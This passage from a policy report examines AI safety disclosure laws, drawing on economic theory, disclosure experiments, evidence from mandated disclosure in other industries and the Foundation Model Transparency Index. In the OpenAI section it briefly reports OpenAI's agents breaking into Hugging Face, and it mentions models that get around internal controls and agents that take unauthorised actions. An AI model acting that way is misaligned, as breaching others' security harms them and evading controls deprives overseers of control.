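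A disclosure law that applies to every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose. Suppose two developers each have 100 customers and a failed safety test to report. If only one publishes, 30 of its customers move to the other. If both publish, customers have no reason to switch. Each developer could therefore sensibly refuse to publish alone but still support a law requiring both to publish.

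A developer may have a less admirable reason to support mandatory disclosure, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. If complying takes $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 5% for one earning $100 million. The smaller company may have to raise its prices or leave the market, and the larger one then gains its customers.

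Evidence from financial reporting suggests that compulsory reporting and compulsory audits affect competition differently. *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (Breuer, 2021) compared industries in which size thresholds made reporting compulsory for different shares of companies. It found that compulsory reporting increased competition. The only effect it found from compulsory audits was a fixed cost that deterred smaller entrants. Illinois's audit requirement applies only to large developers, but it might have the same effect if it also covered small ones.

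Exemptions like this weaken the suspicion that big AI companies support disclosure laws in order to drive out startups. A law can still favour one large company over another, because a developer that already publishes its safety framework and test results has less new work to do.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025) proposed rules for the largest developers that could apply at state, federal or international level. Developers would publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. To exempt small companies, Anthropic suggested thresholds on the order of $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California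 later set its revenue threshold at $500 million.

Anthropic would have had to change little under the proposal. It compared the required framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the burden would have fallen mainly on large competitors that had no such policy. Anthropic also markets itself as a careful company, and comparable reports from every developer would support that claim if its record was better than theirs. It opposed rigid government standards because testing methods go out of date within months. Under the proposal, developers, including Anthropic, would have certified their own compliance.

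But Anthropic also argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing disclosures that were voluntary at the time. Such a law would constrain Anthropic too. A company that wanted only a reputation for openness would be better off staying free to disclose less later.

### OpenAI's change of position

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In a statement published on 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

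News reports disagree about which bill OpenAI previously opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI opposed SB 53. Engadget says it opposed "the bill" in 2024, but that year's bill was SB 1047, which was vetoed. The letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 names SB 1047 and is headed "OPPOSE".

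Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* adds that OpenAI asked Newsom in an August 2025 letter to harmonize state rules with federal and international ones, without naming SB 53. It concludes that OpenAI changed its emphasis and did not withdraw any documented opposition to that law. This account is better supported, although OpenAI may have lobbied against SB 53 without leaving a public letter.

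SB 1047 went well beyond disclosure. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that it would have required companies to be able to shut their models down and to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes. A company could consistently oppose that bill and support a transparency law. But OpenAI objected more broadly, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks, not the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of his bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. Given OpenAI's objection to state regulation, asking a state to tighten its AI law was a real change.

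OpenAI had commercial reasons to make it. After the break-in it had expanded its monitoring and slowed some of its training, and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors. Supporting regulation could also help repair its reputation. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now hopes compatible state laws will become the basis for a national standard, which would spare it from following many different ones.

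The passages Engadget quotes call for monitoring and security, not for more disclosure. Whether the public learned more would depend on which incidents the amended law required developers to report, and to whom.

### Andreessen Horowitz's objection

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, also opposed SB 1047. In a letter of 2 August 2024, the firm said that the bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry (a16z, 2024). Matt Perault later set out the firm's case against broad disclosure laws in *AI Model Facts*. He argues that penalties for mistakes make even a simple report expensive, because a company needs lawyers and staff to check it. Large companies have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none, and different rules in every state would add to the burden. He expects this to leave the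 market with fewer, larger companies.

He also thinks that many proposed disclosures would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are more willing to let governments compel businesses to publish facts than opinions. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California laws, one on assessments of harm to children and the other on reports about content moderation. He argues that a forecast of the risks from a future AI model is also an opinion. That objection is stronger against a requirement to predict catastrophes than against a requirement to publish test results.

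Perault would instead require the developer of a base model to publish a short fact sheet listing the model's release date, languages and training data cutoff, the company's location, links to its terms of service and perhaps scores on standard benchmarks. Companies could compete to disclose more, and he cites Anthropic's policy as an example others might copy. But the fact sheet would mostly contain information that developers already have a commercial reason to publish. It would include nothing on dangerous capabilities or accidents, which competition gives developers little reason to disclose.

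The firm profits when its startups have lower costs and fewer legal risks, so its argument serves its own interest. The argument applies better to laws that cover every developer than to SB 53. A startup that builds on someone else's model and does too little further training to count as a frontier developer has no duties under SB 53. One that trains its own frontier model is exempt from the heavier duties while it is small. However, venture capital firms make most of their money from the few startups that grow very large, and the heavier duties would eventually apply to those startups.

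## Controlled experiments on how people read disclosure and silence

Unravelling depends on people treating silence as bad news, and theory cannot show whether they do. It is hard to tell from real markets too, because outsiders seldom find out what a silent company was hiding and so cannot say whether its customers were suspicious enough. In an experiment, the researcher knows the hidden information and can measure how far participants' guesses are from it.

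### When a sender stays silent

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied silence with a simple game. A sender had private information and could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then judged what it was. The researchers told participants that their cash earnings would depend partly on other people's decisions.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

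Suppose the hidden number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, senders want receivers to guess high, and senders keep quiet about 1 and 2. When the sender is silent, a receiver who understands this will guess 1.5, while a naive receiver, who thinks silence means nothing, will guess 3. If more than a third of receivers are naive, the average guess is above 2, so a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it.

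The senders in the experiment seem to have reasoned this way. Jin and colleagues asked them how they expected receivers to act, and the senders' answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. *Complex Disclosure*, a companion paper by Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), reports that in similar games with repeated feedback, disclosure eventually moved towards the full unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

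Most customers of AI companies get little feedback of this kind. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and customers seldom learn which results it withheld. They may find out from a leak or an accident, but usually long after they have bought the product. A large company that runs its own tests on every model it buys has a better chance of learning what a developer's silence means.

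In the earlier example with safety scores from 0 to 100, developers with scores below 100f/(1 + f) stay silent if a fraction f of customers are naive. When f rises from 20% to 50%, the share of silent developers rises from 17% to 33%. The experiment suggests that f is above zero, but its value among buyers of AI models is unknown.

A column about the experiment, published on the economic research site VoxEU, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could do this for AI models by publishing a list of standard safety tests and marking the ones for which each developer has reported no result. Readers would then see which results are missing without having to know which tests to look for.

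### When a sender must report but can complicate the report

A developer that has to publish a bad result can still make it hard to understand. In their experiment on complexity, Jin and colleagues gave each sender a whole number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully, but could present it either as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that the receiver had to add up. Senders wanted receivers to guess high, and receivers wanted to guess accurately. After each round, both saw the true number and the receiver's guess.

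Senders used five or fewer numbers less than half the time. Over the rounds, they increasingly tended to report an 8, 9 or 10 simply and to split a 1, 2 or 3 into 15 or more numbers. For values in between, they used 15 or more numbers about a third of the time. The splitting was profitable because receivers guessed too high when the true number was low or middling. Feedback did not stop this, even though it had made silence unprofitable in the other games.

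In the 2018 version of *Complex Disclosure*, receivers' stated beliefs showed that they expected senders to use complexity to hide low numbers, but overestimated their own skill at arithmetic. Because complicated reports usually hide low numbers, a receiver who knows that his total may be wrong should lower his guess, but an overconfident receiver trusts his total. The published version is more cautious, and allows that either overconfidence or naivety about what senders were doing could explain the mistakes. A warning that companies hide bad news in long documents might help naive readers, but overconfident readers would probably ignore it, and a simpler document would help them more.

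Grossman thought that when disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough. In this experiment, senders could neither lie nor stay silent, but receivers were still misled. California's ban on false statements would not prevent this, because a report can be accurate and still be very hard to follow.

### A simulated market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Each correct answer earned 30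 coins, worth about 10 pence.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Groups with partial disclosure also saw each system's accuracy in an outside test. All the good systems and a third of the poor ones scored about 90%, while the other poor ones scored about 65%. A high score therefore did not guarantee a good system, just as a model can do well on a public benchmark but badly in use. These six groups had 50 members each.

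Another group of 30 had full disclosure. Nine of their ten systems were poor, but they also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

The first two columns of figures below follow from this design, and the last gives the measured benefit of showing accuracy scores.

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when participants saw the scores |
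|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Erlei and colleagues expected participants working alone to be right about 55% of the time. When six systems were poor, delegating at random was therefore worse than working alone, but delegating to a system with a high score was better than either.

The scores improved results because participants used them to avoid poor systems. They did not make participants delegate more often. Without scores, participants learned little about the market even after 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

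The researchers' figures show that partial disclosure made up for nearly two-thirds of what participants lost when the number of poor systems doubled from three to six, though the researchers write that it made up for almost all of it. Without scores, the doubling cost participants about 39 coins per ten decisions. Participants who faced six poor systems but could see the scores earned about 14 coins less than those who faced three and could not see them. Those 14 coins are worth about half a correct answer per ten decisions.

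When nine systems were poor, the scores were less informative and helped much less. Someone who always picked a system with a high score would still have got a poor one three times in four, so participants cannot have done more than 25 percentage points worse than that. Erlei and colleagues nevertheless report that participants chose poor systems 55 points too often, and suggest that participants may have found the scores harder to use. Most people would have done best not to delegate at all, yet participants with partial or no disclosure delegated about a third of their decisions.

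### Why full disclosure did not lead to full use

Participants with full disclosure could have delegated every decision to a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them 147 coins on average, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30.

Participants almost always chose the good system when they delegated, so they had understood the ratings. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations. Five correct answers were also worth only about 50 pence, which some people might happily give up to make the decisions themselves.

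Participants used AI less than they should have, but nearly all the decisions they did delegate went to the good system. A developer that could prove its model was better would therefore still have won almost all of this smaller market from its competitors.

### Long system cards and rules that require more detail

Erlei and colleagues conclude that regulators should require a few clear indicators instead of exhaustive technical detail. Their results only partly support this. When nine systems were poor, showing accuracy scores added 8 coins per ten decisions, while showing both accuracy and data quality added 91, because the extra detail showed which system was good. Full disclosure in this experiment meant two ratings per system, so it did not test whether people can cope with a long document.

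The complexity experiment is closer to that problem. According to figures that Jin and colleagues cite, companies' annual reports to American regulators grew from an average of about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. General Electric's report for 2014 ran to 257 pages, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244.

A document may be long because a model with many abilities needs many tests, so length alone does not show that the developer wanted to hide something. Jin and colleagues used laboratory experiments partly because outsiders have such difficulty telling whether a company has made a report more complicated than necessary. One way to look for unnecessary complexity in system cards would be to compare how the same document presents good and bad results. If a developer puts its good scores in charts near the front and its failures in the text of an appendix,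 the complexity is probably deliberate.

A rule that requires more detail but doesn't set the format gives developers more places to hide bad news. California's law lets developers choose the format. A legislature could instead require a standard one-page summary, with the same tests in the same order for every model, and a longer document with the details for specialists.

A summary that leaves out the most important danger may reassure people about a poor model, as the accuracy scores could in the simulated market. Participants in that market at least knew that a third of poor systems would score well, whereas AI customers have no such figure for benchmarks.

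Clear writing can also make readers less careful. American Accounting Association (2017) described an experiment in which 203 people recruited online judged a company from its disclosures. Those who read a clearer version relied less on outside information, so the researchers warned that readable disclosures might lead investors to depend too much on what companies tell them. Readers of a clear system card may likewise see less need to look for independent tests of the model.

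### Who reads frontier disclosures

The participants in these experiments were ordinary people playing for small sums. Those in the simulated AI market had little experience with the tasks and rated their familiarity with skin cancer prediction at about 1.6 out of 5. But many readers of system cards and safety frameworks are regulators, large customers, journalists and rival developers, and none of the experiments tested them.

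Specialists should make fewer mistakes with a complicated report because they have more time and training, and a regulator can ask the developer to explain unclear parts. A few specialists can also help everyone else, since a journalist who finds a failed test on page 200 can report it in a headline. The European Union's model reports go to the AI Office, so their length should matter less than it would in a document meant for the public.

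But people who can understand a disclosure don't always have a reason to read it. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players gain by matching one another's choices, as investors do when a share's price depends on what others will pay for it. Players who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to analyse it if they thought the others would not understand it. Qu and colleagues call this coordinated inattention. An investor in an AI company might skip the technical sections of a system card for the same reason. Regulators don't need to match other people's choices, so the problem should affect them less.

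Experts also struggle with uncertain evidence. Erlei and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists made better decisions with AI advice when the AI was certain, but failed to adjust their views properly when it was uncertain. Safety tests on frontier models often give uncertain results too, though judging a developer's report is a different task from reading an X-ray with AI advice.

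These experiments leave two of the report's main questions open. The AI systems in the simulated market were fixed, so no developer could respond to disclosure by testing more, improving its product or withholding a result. A poor system also hurt only the person who chose it, and none of the experiments measured how much customers would pay, or change their choices, to protect strangers from a dangerous model.

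## Evidence from industries where disclosure became mandatory

Laboratory experiments show how people read a disclosure, but not what a company does when it has to publish one. To find out, economists have studied restaurants, mines, water companies and other businesses that governments have forced to disclose. Some of these businesses became safer, while others improved the published figure without improving what it was meant to measure.

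### How the studies work

Most of the studies compare firms covered by a new rule with similar firms that are exempt, before and after the rule takes effect. Suppose accidents fall by 20% at large factories, which must publish their safety records, and by 10% at small ones, which are exempt. Judging by the small factories, accidents would have fallen by 10% anyway, so researchers credit the rule with the other 10 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

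Comparing firms covered by a disclosure rule with exempt firms works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Researchers can check whether their trends matched in earlier years, but something else may affect one group just as the rule begins. If exempt firms also improve, because they expect the rule to reach them or copy their competitors, the comparison understates the rule's effect. It also relies on recorded data, so a firm that improves only its records looks like a success.

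### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began issuing a grade card to each restaurant after its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some parts of the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let owners choose for several months.

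Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 of these restaurants in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). The county inspected restaurants at random times, so they used those still waiting for a card as the comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its inspection score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and lowered it by 1% at C-grade ones. Customers had acted on the grades, which gave owners a reason to clean their kitchens.

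Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years of the study, but roughly 10 of those points came from changes in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.3 to voluntary ones. They cautioned against concluding that voluntary disclosure works nearly as well, because owners may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

Customers also seem to have misread voluntary disclosure. Where displaying the grade card was optional, B- and C-grade restaurants did not do measurably worse than A-grade ones. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers thought a restaurant without a card on display was still waiting for its inspection. This fits the theory that a firm can hide a bad result when outsiders do not know whether it has any result.

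The study's most influential finding, that compulsory hygiene grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more data. Their paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study, and that people cited the finding in 61% of the debates the researchers identified.

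Southern California had been recovering from a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch. Between 1994 and 1999, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles County and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California as if it had also introduced grade cards. The method showed a fall in admissions of about 24% there, close to the 27% it showed for Los Angeles in their data. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of about 20% either way.

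Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen sharply compared with central and northern California, and that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that adding two earlier years of data removed the effect, and that any benefit to those counties would also have undermined the original comparison. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because cases in Orange County began falling before Los Angeles issued any cards. A smaller benefit is still possible. The re-analysis did not cover revenue or inspection scores, so the evidence that customers responded to the cards is stronger than the evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

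### Putting known facts where people will see them

A disclosure rule can change behaviour even if it reveals nothing new. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records, which were already public elsewhere, in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines the rule did not cover, and found that the rule reduced safety citations and injuries, but also labour productivity.

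Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives figures from a working version of the study, covering 151 registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Mine operators report their own injuries, so they could have lowered the count by underreporting. But government inspectors issue the citations, which fell by a similar amount, and the loss of productivity suggests that the mines really were working more carefully.

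Investors appear to have provided the pressure. An early version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when miners are at immediate risk. Some of that loss may reflect the interruption to mining rather than concern about safety. The improvement may also have another cause. Three months before the Act became law, an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company. Other listed owners may have become more careful because of the disaster.

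Drinking-water suppliers had less to fear from investors or competitors, since most households cannot change supplier. A 1996 change to federal law required American suppliers to give customers an annual water-quality report. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail it, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found in 2008 that the duty to mail reports reduced violations of water standards by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers could complain to local officials or vote them out, and managers may have acted to avoid embarrassment. The study did not identify which of these pressures reduced violations.

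Hygiene scores also have more effect when customers see them while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in San Francisco that put official scores on the review site Yelp. Posting the scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

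### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

Alan Mathios examined supermarket sales of salad dressing in New York State before and after the federal government made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. His study, published in 2000, found that every low-fat dressing had carried a label voluntarily, but most of the fattier ones had not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not tell the moderately fatty ones from the fattiest. Unravelling was incomplete even though fat is cheap to measure, a false label is easy to expose, and many shoppers in the early 1990s wanted less fat.

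Once all dressings had labels, those with the most fat lost market share. This shows that the missing labels had kept information from shoppers that they cared about. It is weaker evidence of how much the law changed their diets, because the rule covered every brand at once and fat was already going out of fashion. The drop in market share also does not show that manufacturers made any particular dressing healthier.

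Good firms sometimes withhold information too. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. The American Economic Association's summary notes that many of the best restaurants chose not to disclose. Economists call this countersignalling. A restaurant with an excellent reputation may not post its A because doing so would group it with many ordinary restaurants. Customers who assumed that every restaurant without a posted grade was bad would then avoid some of the best ones.

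Reputation was not a full substitute for posted hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain and having regular customers both encouraged good hygiene. However, franchised restaurants tended to free-ride on their chain's reputation, and posted grades still significantly improved hygiene.

### Improving the figure instead of the product

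Inspectors distorted some of the Los Angeles grades. Inspection scores were spread smoothly before the grade cards were introduced, but afterwards an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought this was most likely because inspectors overlooked a minor violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003, but some of that increase may be leniency. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* (2012) found uniform grade inflation in San Diego. New York's grades were unreliable because inspectors differed so much from one another.

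Hospitals can improve their reported results by turning away sicker patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 50 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 50 sicker ones, of whom 9% die. The overall death rate is 5%. If the surgeon turns away 40 of the sicker patients, the rate falls to about 2.3% with no improvement in skill. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but doctors can see signs of risk that the official data don't include.

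Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41% in three years. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues argued in 2003 that such figures could not show whether patients as a whole were better off, because they left out patients whom surgeons had turned away. Dranove's team compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published death rates for bypass surgery, with those in other states. They included everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. After the reports began, patients were better matched to hospitals, but surgery shifted towards healthier people, costs rose, and sicker patients did worse. The team concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

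Water suppliers could also avoid violations by taking extra samples. Under the federal rule on bacteria at the time, a supplier that took 40 or more samples a month broke the rule if more than 5% tested positive. Three positives out of 40 is 7.5%, a violation. If the supplier takes another 20 samples and all are clean, the rate falls to 5% and there is no violation, although the water is the same. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found in 2009 that suppliers in Massachusetts were doing this, and that many more violations would have occurred if they had taken only the required number of samples. Extra sampling may therefore account for some of the improvement in the earlier water study, particularly for bacteria.

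The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires American plants to publish how much of each listed chemical they release. On the day the first figures came out in 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value, according to a 1995 study by James Hamilton. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies with the largest losses went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Managers responded to the attention the figures drew from journalists and investors, but plants report their own pollution and can change their estimates, so some of the reported cuts may not be real.

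Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, but the fall is hard to interpret. Reporting began with the law, so there are no comparable figures from before it. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked the reports against government air monitors and found that large reported cuts were not always matched by cleaner air. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also did not follow the pattern usual in genuine measurements, which suggests that some plants had reported inaccurately.

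### When mandates worked

| Result | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Mine safety; probably drinking water | Managers could fix the problem, somebody with power over them saw the record, and outsiders did some of the measuring |
| Gaming | Choice of heart patients; extra water samples; some pollution reports; restaurant scores of exactly 90 | The firm or a sympathetic inspector controlled part of the measurement, often near a pass mark |
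| Little or no effect | Nursing-home report cards; food-borne illness in Los Angeles | People hardly changed their choices, or causes outside the firm's control dominated the outcome |

Improvement and gaming often occurred together. A restaurant owner could clean the kitchen and still benefit from a generous inspector. The relative cost of the two responses mattered. Taking 20 more water samples costs less than repairing a treatment plant. Gaming is harder for a mine, which cannot easily hide a citation that a government inspector has written.

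Investors who saw the disclosures put pressure on mine owners and polluters, even though the investors themselves were in no danger.

Even a strong audience needs to trust disclosed figures before it will act on them. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that school grades affected house prices at first but lost influence because they fluctuated too much from year to year. They also cite a nursing home study in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes, though the effect was minimal.

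### A rule on disclosing AI use

The closest study involving AI concerns Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products and creative projects. Since 29 August 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to say whether and how they used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) examined 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the change, using keywords to identify AI-related projects and comparing them with the rest.

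The comparison suggests that after the rule took effect, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than they otherwise would have. The penalty was larger when AI had done most of the work or the tone was very enthusiastic, and smaller when the creator explained the use of AI in detail or wrote in a personal, candid way. In online experiments that varied the wording, people who read a less convincing disclosure thought the creator was less competent or suspected exaggeration about AI.

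Most of the AI-related projects in Wang and Liang's study probably did not disclose any AI use, although they describe the fall as the effect on projects that did. About 15% of the projects in the sample were AI-related. If that share held after the change, roughly 3,000 of the 20,514 projects that ended after it were AI-related, but only 1,220 disclosed AI use. The comparison may therefore also reflect a wider loss of enthusiasm for AI projects, although the two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the change.

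This study is about the use of AI in products, not the risks of frontier models. Backers may have punished the disclosure of AI itself, but the study did not measure whether the projects they avoided were worse or whether creators began to use AI differently. A frontier developer does not have to tell customers that its product contains AI, because they already know. The study also found that a specific account of a sensitive fact did less damage than a cheerful one, and this may apply to frontier developers too.

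### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

The restaurant study could compare thousands of businesses, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. California's law covers all the large ones that operate there, so there is no similar exempt group to compare them with. A researcher could instead compare how much developers disclose on different subjects. If they began to report more fully on catastrophic risks, which the law covers, but not on errors in ordinary use, which it mostly does not, that would be some evidence that the law had worked. Journalists and regulators can also watch each company more easily when there are so few.

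The effect of disclosure on rare and severe harms is hard to measure. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for food-borne illness, and the effect of restaurant grade cards was still hard to detect. Ho and colleagues began their re-analysis after finding that even a 20% reduction would be difficult to confirm in a trial they were planning in Seattle. Serious AI accidents are much rarer. If a law cut them from an average of two a year to one, researchers would need roughly 12 years of records from before the law and 12 from after to have an even chance of confirming the change statistically. Reporting laws also make past and present figures hard to compare, as with toxic emissions, because nobody counted the earlier events in the same way.

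A partial solution may be to track dangerous conditions, which mine inspectors record in citations before anyone is hurt and which are much more common than deaths. The equivalents in AI would be failed safeguards, unauthorised actions by agents and breaches of a developer's own safety framework. Most of these fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the state's incident reports will be of limited help.

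Frontier AI has no agreed scale like the one used by Los Angeles restaurant inspectors, who took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. Developers also choose many of their own tests. For both reasons, they have more opportunities for gaming than most of the firms in these studies. Repeating a test until the average looks acceptable would be like taking extra water samples, and dropping the hardest questions would be like turning away the sickest patients.

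**Fast product turnover.** Most of the improvement in restaurant scores came within six months, and a restaurant usually has the same kitchen a year later, but an AI developer may have replaced a model by the time outsiders have studied its results. Test scores therefore go out of date sooner than information about how a company tests its models, controls access and responds to accidents, since those practices may last through several releases. A mine's record is similarly useful to investors because it helps them predict how the owner will run the mine next year.

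The effect sizes in these studies do not carry over to frontier AI. An 11% fall in mine citations is almost no help in estimating how much a law would reduce the risk of a dangerous model. The finding that firms game whatever they have to publish applies at least as strongly to frontier AI, because developers control so much of the measurement. The evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps also applies, since those gaps appeared even in markets where verification was much easier.

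The mine-safety result applies less strongly to AI companies. Investors can respond to an AI company's safety record if they see it and expect accidents to cost the company money, but if its shares are not publicly traded, managers have no daily share price to show them how investors are reacting. The evidence that customers reward safer firms applies least well to AI, because diners were protecting themselves rather than strangers.

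## Audits of what AI developers publish, before and after the first laws

Evidence from restaurants, mines and hospitals can only suggest how AI developers will respond to disclosure laws. Several researchers have studied the developers directly by recording what is missing from what they publish. Most of this work covers voluntary disclosure because the main laws are new, but a few studies extend into the first year of mandatory disclosure.

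### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, is the broadest of these audits. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the third edition as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, so the Index covers frontier developers and some smaller companies.

The researchers ask 100 questions about each company's flagship model, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used in training. A company gets a point for each satisfactory answer it has made public, and can dispute its score before publication. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

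| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote reports, which could include things they had never published |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

These averages are not comparable across editions. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions because the researchers asked for it. Assuming each of those disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, the same as in 2025.

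The 2025 questions were also harder. For example, a company now has to name its five largest sources of each kind of training data. The project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the researchers set a higher standard for several questions to make sure the answers were useful. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

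The newcomers do not explain the whole fall, since six companies scored lower than a year earlier. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions could account for much of this. Mistral's drop may also reflect that it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, though Anthropic did the same and lost only 5 points.

Companies that stopped publishing something are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to build its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. The rankings also changed among the six companies that the Index has scored every time. Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

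IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the Index, and earned six points that no other company did. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each.

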